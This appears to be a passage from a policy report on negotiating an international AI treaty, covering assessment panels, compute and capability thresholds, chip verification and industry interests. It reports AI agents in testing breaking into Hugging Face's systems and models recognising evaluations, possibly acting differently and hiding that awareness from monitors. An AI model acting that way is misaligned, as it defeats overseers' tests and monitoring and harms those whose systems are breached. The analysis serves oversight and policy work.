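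The Group also drew on a wide range of countries. The Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts, to give it its full name, listed contributions from 32 of them in one report, including the United States, the Soviet Union, China, India and Pakistan. They ran three global trials:

- In 1984 they exchanged mainly basic measurements, such as the time a wave reached each station.
- In the second trial, which they agreed on in 1987 and completed in 1991, they also exchanged and analysed full recordings.
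- The third began full operation on 1 January 1995, a year into the negotiations on a comprehensive test ban. *GSETT 3* (1994) describes the plan as an operationally realistic test of an international system.

Delegates negotiating the treaty could therefore look at a working prototype. Seismic monitoring was the most developed of the four technologies in the treaty's monitoring system, and Ringdal (1996) gives the Group much of the credit. The other three were to detect radioactivity, sound waves in the air and sound waves in the sea. Ola Dahlman, the Swedish scientist who chaired the Group from 1982 to 1996, then headed the new treaty organisation's work on verification until 2006, according to the Asan Plenum.

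The Group took almost twenty years to get this far. For most of that time nobody was negotiating a comprehensive ban, and the Group could not make governments want one. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, because 44 named states must ratify it and several, including the United States and China, have not. Still, unlike the scientists of 1958, the experts had something ready when governments finally wanted to negotiate.

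### A shared model: mining the seabed

The Law of the Sea conference, which ran from 1973 to 1982, had to decide what companies should pay to mine metal-rich nodules on the deep ocean floor. No company had yet mined them commercially, so delegates had no record of profits to use as a guide. Many delegates from developing countries suspected that the companies would make huge profits, while the companies warned that high charges would stop the industry from developing.

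A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led by J. Daniel Nyhart, had built a computer model of a mining project from exploration to the sale of the metal. A user entered costs, metal prices and proposed charges, and the model calculated the company's rate of return. Anyone who distrusted an assumption could change it and see how much the rate of return changed.

Roger Fisher and William Ury describe the effect in their negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes* (1981). India, speaking for developing countries, had proposed an initial fee of $60 million per site, and the United States wanted no initial fee at all. Companies would have had to pay about five years before a mine earned anything. For a company that needs a return of 15% a year, paying $60 million that early is equivalent to paying about $121 million when revenue begins. The model showed that such a fee would make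 mining almost impossible, and the Indian delegate agreed to reconsider. It also showed that companies could afford some initial fee, and the American delegates, who had relied mostly on the mining companies for information, changed their position too.

James Sebenius, who served on the US delegation, analyses the episode in *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* (1984). American public money had helped pay for the model, which could have discredited it with developing countries. But its builders were academics, they discussed its weaknesses openly, and they explained it at informal seminars that Quaker and Methodist groups arranged for delegates. Delegates could make concessions based on the model's results without seeming to give in to an opponent. The model also helped negotiators find trades. Companies worried most about paying before they had earned anything, while developing countries worried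 most about missing out if mining proved lucrative. Under the final text, a company could choose to pay a smaller royalty plus a share of its profits that rose with its returns.

The model could not settle who should control the seabed. The United States refused to sign the convention in 1982, largely because of its mining provisions. Commercial mining had still not begun by 1994, when governments set aside most of the charges they had carefully negotiated. Agreeing on a model had helped them reach a deal, but their expectations about the industry were wrong.

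### A standing panel: the climate

Governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988. Its scientists assess published research in long reports, and government delegations then approve a summary line by line. With 195 member states, the process usually takes five to seven years, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024).

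Approval makes the summary useful in negotiations, because delegates cannot easily dispute a sentence that their own government has accepted. It also lets governments remove what they dislike. The economist Robert Stavins described in an open letter how this happened in Berlin in 2014, to a section on international cooperation that drew on a chapter he had helped to lead. A small group of delegates spent about two hours on the section and could agree only by cutting anything that made one of them uncomfortable. They deleted almost three quarters of the text. Many of them also represented their countries in the climate treaty talks, so they were editing the evidence on their own work.

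The full chapter survived, and approval had gone better on questions of physical science. In 1995 Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted a statement that people were affecting the climate, but governments eventually accepted that the evidence suggested a "discernible" human influence. Even so, letting any government object pulls the account of the facts towards what the least willing government will accept, much as Underdal's law describes for treaty duties. The ozone treaty's panels report without needing governments to approve their text.

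### What the AI bodies can and cannot do

**The International AI Safety Report** most resembles the climate panel's long reports, but governments do not have to approve its text. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 Bletchley summit. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated an adviser, but Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the text. They can therefore publish every year and say things that some governments dislike. But no government has to accept their findings, and they summarise existing research instead of running trials. Pouget and colleagues also wrote that the first version could not use classified or proprietary data, and that most of the few dozen countries involved were rich.

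**The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI** also resembles the climate panel, but governments appoint its members and do not approve its text. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel and the related Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Two American and two Chinese experts nevertheless serve on the panel in a personal capacity.

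The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) produced its *Preliminary Report* about three months after its first meeting. The report represents a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. A full report is due in 2027. The panel must stay "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it may not examine military uses of AI. Excluding military uses would be awkward in treaty talks, since fear of a rival's military advantage is one of the main reasons a government might refuse to sign.

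The first limit is hard to keep. At the UN Security Council in September, Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, called for frontier AI to be licensed, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). A government that opposes licensing may now find it easier to dismiss the panel's science as advocacy. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, so the panel and the report are not fully independent checks on each other.

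**The network of government AI institutes** is the closest counterpart to the Group of Scientific Experts. Its members include the American, British, Japanese and Singaporean institutes, and they have run joint tests of models, including AI agents. But China is not a member, whereas the Group included seismologists from both sides of the Cold War. Governments also have not asked the network to design a monitoring system for a treaty. That work need not take twenty years, since a trial on AI models can take weeks and does not require instruments around the world.

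No AI body offers anything like the MIT model. Someone could build one to estimate how many training runs a given compute threshold would cover, or what mandatory tests would cost developers. It would be much less useful for estimating the risk of catastrophe. The UN panel acknowledges in its first thematic brief that there is "no reliable estimate" of how likely the worst outcomes are, as quoted in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026). Delegates could change the assumptions in a model of that risk as freely as they did in MIT's, but they would have little to check them against.

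### Scientists alone, or governments too?

Pouget and colleagues think no single body can be fast, rigorous and politically accepted at once, so they proposed two. The UN would produce a broad report every few years, with governments involved much as they are in the climate panel. Independent scientists would write a separate annual report on advanced AI, hosted by the network of institutes, the OECD or the International Science Council, a non-governmental body. Each host has drawbacks. For example, the OECD is experienced but widely seen as a club of rich countries, and the Science Council's funding is less secure.

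Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, tried to combine speed and government approval in one UN body. A committee of 15 to 20 experts would write the annual report. A council of 40 states could then amend or approve it by a two-thirds majority. If all 40 voted, it would take 27 to change a sentence and 14 to withhold approval. Any council member could add a footnote of dissent, but none could delete text alone. Working groups could also publish their own reports as preliminary drafts before the council saw them, so governments could not keep the evidence secret while they argued.

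The UN did not adopt either plan. Developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the panel, while rich countries strongly opposed any channel for political influence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Its author, Tony Oweke, had negotiated for the developing countries.

| Arrangement | Who writes | What governments can change | Time for each report |
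|---|---|---|---|
| Climate panel | Scientists | Any line of the summary, by consensus | Five to seven years |
| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts | Nothing, though their nominees can comment | One year |
| UN panel on AI | 40 appointed experts | Nothing | One year, plus short briefs |
| Morse and colleagues' proposal | 15 to 20 experts and working groups | Any wording, by two thirds of 40 states | One year, plus updates |

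Pouget and colleagues had warned against a purely scientific panel inside the UN, fearing that it would give too little attention to advanced AI and still lack the legitimacy that governments' involvement brings. The *Preliminary Report* supports the first concern, since it covers farming, education, child safety and the languages that AI serves poorly as well as frontier models. But it came out within months. A panel modelled on the UN's climate panel that started work in March 2026 might not have reported until the 2030s, when its findings on frontier AI would have been useless.

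A treaty needs the consent of the United States, the most important dissenter, and voting would not secure it. The United States lost the vote on the panel's membership by 117 to 2, and a council like the one Morse and colleagues propose could outvote it on the panel's findings as well. But it would hardly feel bound by a text it had opposed. For reaching a treaty, it may be more useful to have American and Chinese experts endorse a short list of facts than to have 117 governments approve a long report.

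### Evidence that only the companies hold

All these designs assume that the experts can see the evidence. The UN panel reports that, apart from some legally required disclosures, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Developers also design most of the safety tests and set their own risk thresholds. Assurance of safety therefore "largely depends on developer goodwill".

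In 1958 the data came from one government's bomb tests, and the other side distrusted them. With AI, most of the best evidence comes from a few American companies. Chinese delegates could dismiss it as an American claim, and American delegates could do the same with results from Chinese developers. The seabed talks are a more hopeful precedent, because a model built by an outside team at MIT let delegates check what the mining companies had told them. That team could estimate the cost of a ship or a smelter from the outside, but nobody can work out what an unreleased AI model can do without access to it.

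Pouget and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries that would collect company data, remove commercial secrets and pass on the rest. Reporting requirements, or legal protection for firms that disclose problems, could encourage companies to be candid. Morse and colleagues would bar people with current ties to industry from the main committee but allow up to three in each working group. The committee would also consult an industry council at least three times a year. Morse and colleagues reason that nobody knows more about the models than the companies do. By contrast, four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies, by Oweke's count. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) alleges that the panel also has close ties to donors who helped finance OpenAI and Anthropic.

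Even when the basic facts are public, experts can disagree about what kind of problem they reveal. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN panel examined the incident in its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel says that the immediate lesson is neglected cybersecurity, but it is more concerned about training methods that can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. Tucker and colleagues reply that the system did what its developer had built it to do, and that the panel turned corporate misconduct into a technical mystery. Delegates who accept the panel's reading will want rules on training and control, while those who agree with Tucker and colleagues will put liability first. The panel did discuss liability, so the dispute is mostly about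 emphasis, but it could still affect what delegates put in a first draft.

A treaty could oblige companies to hand over their test results, but negotiators need those results before the treaty exists. Until then, they depend on what developers volunteer and what existing laws let governments demand. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission require information from foreign developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU.

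## What technical questions would negotiators have to settle?

Drafters first have to specify which AI systems the treaty covers. Companies need to know in advance whether their next model will be covered, and they shouldn't be able to avoid the treaty by changing how they train the model. Most proposals use a compute threshold or a capability threshold.

### Compute thresholds and how they age

Current laws mostly set thresholds based on the number of calculations, or operations, used to train a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites thresholds of 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump later revoked. Laws in California and New York also use 10^26.

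Developers can work out how many operations a training run will need before they start it. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues for compute thresholds partly because this advance estimate lets a government step in before a dangerous model exists. The burden also falls on few firms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a handful of companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

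The drawback is that the same number of operations produces a more capable model every year, because researchers keep finding better ways to train. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that training becomes about six times as efficient each year. If that continues, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^26 / 6^t operations t years from now.

| When | Operations needed | Chips for a four-month run | Electricity |
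|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 25,000 | 35 megawatts |
| In one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,200 | 6 megawatts |
| In two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 700 | 1 megawatt |

The last two columns are rough estimates that assume Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and drawing 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. With newer chips, fewer would be needed.

At this rate, a threshold would have to halve about every four and a half months to keep covering the same abilities. Cutting it from 10^26 to 10^25 would make up for about 15 months of progress. Even under the ozone treaty's adjustment procedure, which has a six-month delay, a new threshold would be about two and a half times too high on the day it took effect.

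The calculation may exaggerate how fast small projects catch up, because some new methods help large training runs more than small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines a technique that makes training four times as efficient at 10^25 operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. The effect should be much weaker across the table's range, which spans less than a factor of 40.

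There is already evidence that 10^26 is too high. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer operations than that. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said a cut-off at 10^26 alone could miss some highly capable models. Anthropic has proposed 10^25 since June. It expects the lower figure to affect it more than most of its rivals, because it believes it trains models more efficiently.

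On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that, given the word "most", the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26. If so, the threshold still covers the very top of the range, but not much below it.

Developers can also get more out of a model without a bigger initial training run. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) identifies two increasingly important ways to do this: reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and using more computing power when the finished model runs. A treaty could cover the first by adding up the computing power used in every stage of training, including later runs that build on an earlier model. The second is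 harder to cover because users can spend as much computing power on a question as they can afford. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing regime imposes a duty based on computing power used this way.

Negotiators could also limit what a company does with all its chips. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments use so much of it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) illustrates such a limit with a company that cuts the share of its computing power used to make models more capable from 66% to 20%. This limit wouldn't become outdated in the same way, although better algorithms would still make each remaining experiment more productive. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't precisely define capabilities research, and companies would have a strong incentive to classify their experiments as something else.

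### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold refers directly to what the treaty is meant to control. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is just as dangerous if it took a tenth of the usual computing power to train. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use such thresholds in their voluntary safety frameworks, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes.

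Tests come late because nobody can test a model before it exists. By the time a model crosses the threshold, someone could steal it or its developer could already be using it. Tests can also miss dangers that nobody thought to look for, which is why *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* favors compute as the main trigger.

There is no agreed unit of capability either. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as a thermometer does. A treaty therefore could not sensibly require members to keep their models "20% less capable". It would have to name particular tasks and define what counts as success.

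Negotiators would also have to settle how to decide when a developer has reached a threshold. One threshold in Anthropic's own policy concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI improves. In November 2026 the company told investors that it had met this threshold, based on its expectations for future models. A day earlier it had published a document saying that it did not think its newest released model met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true. Under a treaty, whether a company had to stop work could depend on whether the threshold applied to forecasts or observations, so negotiators would have to specify which one counts.

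In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss, a measure that falls between compute and capability. It shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Officials could check it before reinforcement learning begins, and it has been a good guide to a model's later strength. Kaplan objects to basing a limit on it, and OpenAI's own curve supports him. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored only 137 on Anthropic's index of general capability, while o3 scored 149, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A limit set between the two losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the stronger o3. Kaplan adds that developers could make their loss look worse with almost no downside, whereas a model that does badly on general tests is hard to sell.

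Negotiators could combine a compute threshold with tests. *Beyond Training* treats such a threshold as a useful first screen. Exceeding it might only oblige a developer to notify the treaty body and submit to tests, and the results would determine whether heavier duties apply. Because notifying takes little effort, the threshold could be low enough to catch efficient developers, though this would mean some paperwork for harmless models. Test results could then show when the threshold needed lowering again.

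*Frontier AI Auditing* avoids fixed numbers by defining frontier AI as models no more than a year behind the best. That definition never goes out of date, but a dangerous model would stop meeting it after a year or so without becoming any safer.

### Testing a model that recognises the test

Any capability threshold depends on tests, and recent models often recognise when they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a government test of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

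A model can consider that it may be in a test without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic looked inside the model for signs that awareness of the test had changed its behavior. In 43% of the transcripts from audits of Mythos 5.2, those signs linked the awareness to a specific choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic said little about how the choices changed. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the audits made the model look slightly better than it is or much better.

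Car regulators have met a simpler version of this problem. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise laboratory emissions tests and run cleanly only during them, which came to light in 2015. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model may come to behave differently in tests without anyone at the company intending it, so a rule against deliberate cheating would not be enough. Apollo Research (2026) warns that the problem will become harder to detect as models improve, because more capable models will probably be better at concealing that they have noticed a test.

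When capability tests are wrong, they usually underestimate the model. A model can fail at a task it is able to do, but it can't easily succeed at one beyond its ability unless it has seen the answers. A treaty that used test scores as a legal trigger could therefore treat a high score as proof that a model has crossed the threshold and a low score as provisional. The developer would have to back up a low score, for example by training a copy of the model on the dangerous task and showing that it still fails.

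Good behaviour is much harder to establish. If a model might behave well only because it recognises a test, passing shows little about how it will behave in use. Outside monitors can watch the model at work, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A treaty that let a developer release any model that behaved well in an official test would rely on evidence that is getting worse.

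Negotiators would also have to decide when testing must happen. In November 2026 Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on its capability index, while its strongest released model scored 179.4. A duty to test before release would not have covered the stronger model, even though Anthropic's staff were already using it. The duty should start when training ends or earlier. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and OpenAI has made a similar commitment. A treaty could require this of every covered developer.

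### What inspectors could check

Members also need a way to tell whether their rivals keep to the limits. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how the United States and China might check on each other and assume that a well-resourced government may be trying to cheat. They propose tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because few firms make the chips and a cheating government could spread one training run over several small sites.

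**Chip registries.** Each government would declare its AI chips, inspectors would count them, and factories would report new ones. Cameras would show whether any chip left its building. Governments could start this immediately, although chips that had already been smuggled might never appear in the registry. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes lighter checks that can reveal a violation but not prevent one. An auditor can direct someone through a data centre on a video call, or a seller can demand at short notice that a customer send back a randomly chosen chip.

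**Data-centre inspections.** *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. On the assumptions behind the table above, 100,000 chips could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in a month, so an annual visit might come long after the model was complete. Inspectors would have to be on site most of the time or leave monitoring equipment behind. Still, seven of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares rely on inspectors on site.

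Counting chips doesn't show what they are doing. A data centre could log all its work and let inspectors re-run a sample to see whether the results match. It would then have to show that the unexplained time was too short for a forbidden run. Dean and Larsen think thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6% even when companies have strong reasons to cheat. In a centre with 100,000 chips, 6% of a month's work is about 6 × 10^24 operations. A cheat could hide a run of 10^25 operations in two months, but would need 16 months to hide one of 10^26. A lower compute threshold therefore requires more accurate auditing.

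Scher and Thiergart also favour restricting the connections between chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could exchange data freely with each other but have only a narrow link to the outside. Users' questions and the model's answers would fit through this link, but the huge flow of data needed to train one model across many groups would not. This requires only small changes to existing technology. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes checking the traffic where the data centre connects to the outside world, so that the two sides would not have to agree on a processor they both trust.

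**Power and satellite monitoring.** A site drawing 35 megawatts needs large cooling equipment and a substantial grid connection, which satellites and electricity records can reveal. A site drawing one megawatt could sit inside an ordinary factory. Two years of progress at the sixfold rate would therefore make a hidden run of today's size very hard to find, when it is now fairly easy. Power readings are also a poor guide to what the chips are doing, since an operator could probably disguise training as ordinary use.

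**On-chip devices.** Servers around the world could check roughly where a chip is by sending it signals and timing its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within five milliseconds means the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server. But each chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can answer from somewhere else. A more ambitious design adds a sealed processor that monitors the chip's work and destroys itself if someone opens it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one version would take less than two years to design and test, after which engineers could fit it to existing chips. Only four of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* need on-chip devices.

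**Whistleblowers.** A large training run needs many engineers, and any of them might report it. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well, and these can reveal activity that no instrument would detect, such as secret work on better algorithms. A treaty could require members to protect people who report violations, but a government that was cheating would be unlikely to protect the person who exposed it.

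Scher and Thiergart conclude that the vast majority of these verification methods needed years of research, but that physical access can often substitute for the missing technology. Governments could therefore have a treaty quickly if they accepted intrusive inspections, but they would have to wait if they insisted on discreet devices.

### Protecting trade and military secrets

Intrusive inspections put companies' trade secrets at risk. The evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. That may satisfy readers who trust METR, but if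 Washington could not see the evidence, it would be unlikely to accept a finding that a Chinese laboratory was complying.

Some verification methods reveal less confidential information than others. An on-chip device can report a chip's general location without giving the address. Inspectors can re-run declared work in a data centre that both sides have checked for leaks, although building one that the United States and China both trust would be difficult. For model tests, some chips have a sealed area that runs only code both sides have approved, so the evaluator doesn't see the model's parameters and the developer doesn't see the test questions. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a determined government.

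Arms control offers lower-tech solutions. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors counted warheads that were covered to hide their design. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection of a site in another member state. The host may cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is complying. This right is hard to use in practice, since members requested no challenge inspections in the convention's first 25 years.

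Inspectors could check military data centres in the same way. They might count the chips and confirm that the connections between them had too little bandwidth for large-scale training, without learning what the chips were being used for. Armed forces would still have to reveal how much computing power they had, and some would refuse. If the treaty exempted military sites for that reason, a government could move a forbidden training run to a military base.

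### What belongs in the treaty and what in its annexes

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is also a useful model for keeping numbers up to date. Its main text bans chemical weapons and defines them by purpose, so any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry or medicine, and holds an amount consistent with that use. An annex lists specific chemicals in three schedules, which set out what members must declare and what inspectors may visit. An AI treaty could divide its duties similarly.

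| Schedule | Example | Main duty | Possible counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | A member may hold no more than one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals together | Systems allowed only in a few supervised laboratories |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | Declare sites that handle more than a tonne a year | Models that developers must declare and test |
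| 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | Declare sites that make more than 30 tonnes a year | Large groups of chips, open to occasional inspection |

Member governments can change the schedules without ratifying an amendment. A member proposes a change, the convention's technical staff evaluate it, and the 41-state Executive Council makes a recommendation. If the council favours the change and no member objects within 90 days, it is approved and normally binds all members 180 days later. If a member objects, the full conference decides, and it can adopt the change by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus.

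Changing the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention can take about a year even if nobody objects, which is quick for a treaty but slow for AI. In that time, the right compute threshold would fall by a factor of six. Members first added chemicals to the schedules in November 2019, after attackers had used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, and the additions took effect in June 2020. The delay did less harm than it might have because the convention's general ban already covered Novichok as a weapon. Listing it added duties to declare it and accept inspections.

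A similar general clause would stop an AI treaty from depending entirely on its latest numerical threshold. But the clause could not be based on the developer's purpose, since a developer might lose control of a system built with good intentions. It would have to describe the danger, for example a system that could evade its operators' control and cause mass casualties. That wording leaves much more room for argument than the name of a chemical, so the treaty would have to rely more on its annex.

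The annex could hold the items most likely to change, which are the thresholds, the approved tests, the list of chips in the registry and the ratios for comparing types of chip. The main text would contain the general duty, the rights of inspectors, the voting rules and the terms for leaving. Governments will more readily let a committee revise a list than widen inspectors' access to their military sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes a similar distinction. Its rules on challenge inspections are in an annex, but they are excluded from the simplified amendment procedure.

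To keep up with AI, negotiators could write a falling threshold into the annex at the start, for instance one that halves every five months unless members vote to stop it. The limit would then keep tightening even if members deadlocked. Someone would still need the power to correct the schedule if it proved too fast or too slow. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes letting members change the thresholds after the treaty takes effect, under an executive council that starts with only the United States and China. The paper argues that fewer parties can act faster.

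Revisions to the treaty's annex might not automatically change domestic law. In 2006 an American appeals court held that a decision by the ozone treaty's members about exemptions for a pesticide, methyl bromide, was not in itself enforceable law in the United States. Congress could avoid this problem by passing a law that covers the annex and any later revisions, but legislators would then be agreeing to limits they had not seen.

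## How can those who want rapid development be included?

A treaty on advanced AI could not work without the governments that see rapid development as an advantage, and inspectors would need help from the companies that train the models to verify compliance. Supporters of rapid development want it for different reasons, so an offer that persuades a chip-maker may not interest a defence official. Negotiators therefore need to know whose objection they are answering.

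### Who wants speed, and why

Some of the companies building AI fastest also ask for limits. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators working inside each company, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. He also suggested letting the government block training or releases, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed "evolving limits" on how far AI may surpass people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each increase. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, backed a British call for a global pact on human control of AI, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

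None of these companies wants to stop. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes building smarter AI as "imperative". They need a treaty to bind their rivals too, because competitors who privately agree to slow down together may break antitrust law.

The companies that resist limits have different reasons. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, saying it went beyond the law. Nvidia sells chips, so a cap on computing power would reduce its sales, but a requirement to test models would hardly affect it. Small developers worry about the cost of compliance.

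Investors in AI companies have paid for growth. Anthropic's share sale in November raised about $81 billion, the most on record, according to the Associated Press. The buyers had been warned of the risks. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) points out that about 80 of the prospectus's 261 pages dealt with risks, including catastrophic ones. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also helped to start Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that opposes much state regulation of AI. Brockman, one of the two men who signed OpenAI's call for limits, gave money to the fund as well.

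Officials in Washington want rapid development mainly for the sake of national power. President Trump says the race with China will have no "second place". The White House's *Executive Order on Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* describes AI as a technology that will define growth, national security and competitiveness for decades.

### The case for speed

If AI is going to save lives, delaying it means that some people will die who could have been saved. Amodei makes this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), although he wants to slow down. He writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen put it more bluntly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023): "any deceleration of AI will cost lives".

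About 60 million people die each year. If AI will eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a three-month delay would result in roughly 1.5 million deaths that AI could have prevented. The delay would still save more lives than were lost if it cut the chance of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people by more than about one in 5,000. So even if the benefits are very large, the argument depends mainly on whether delay reduces the danger at all, and many advocates of speed think it does not. The figure of 1.5 million is also probably too high for a treaty that limited only frontier training, since researchers could go on using existing models to look for drugs. And the benefits will come only if AI stays under control. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts that it will turn out well more than he argues for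 it.

The second argument is that if careful countries slow down and others do not, the least careful governments will end up with the most capable systems. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." Amodei accepts much of this argument. He wants to prevent authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, and he thinks that well-built AI will be among the best defences against AI that someone builds carelessly or misuses. The argument is strong against slowing down alone, but much weaker against a verified treaty that includes China. On 29 September, Trump gave a different reason for refusing to cooperate much with China, which was that America was leading. "Why would I want to do anything?" he asked. He seems to value the lead for its own sake, and no verification system can address that.

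Rules can also protect the firms that already dominate the industry. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs and start-ups cannot. He has a point. If audits and resident evaluators cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company with $20 billion in revenue, but all the revenue of a start-up with $20 million. A compute threshold could exempt the start-up for a while, but it would cover smaller firms each time members lowered it to keep up with better training methods.

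### What three other industries did

The chemical industry helped to write the Chemical Weapons Convention, which regulates it. During the 1980s, manufacturers from the United States, Europe, Japan and Australia advised the governments negotiating the treaty, and at a 1989 conference in Canberra they publicly supported a ban. Governments rehearsed inspections at working plants, including one in West Virginia, to find out how much an inspector needed to see. Companies pressed for confidentiality rules and for thresholds that would exempt sites handling small amounts. The Chemical Manufacturers Association lobbied for the treaty when it reached the US Senate in 1997, and the Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26. The association had warned that American firms could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the country stayed out, because members would have to stop trading some chemicals with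 non-members.

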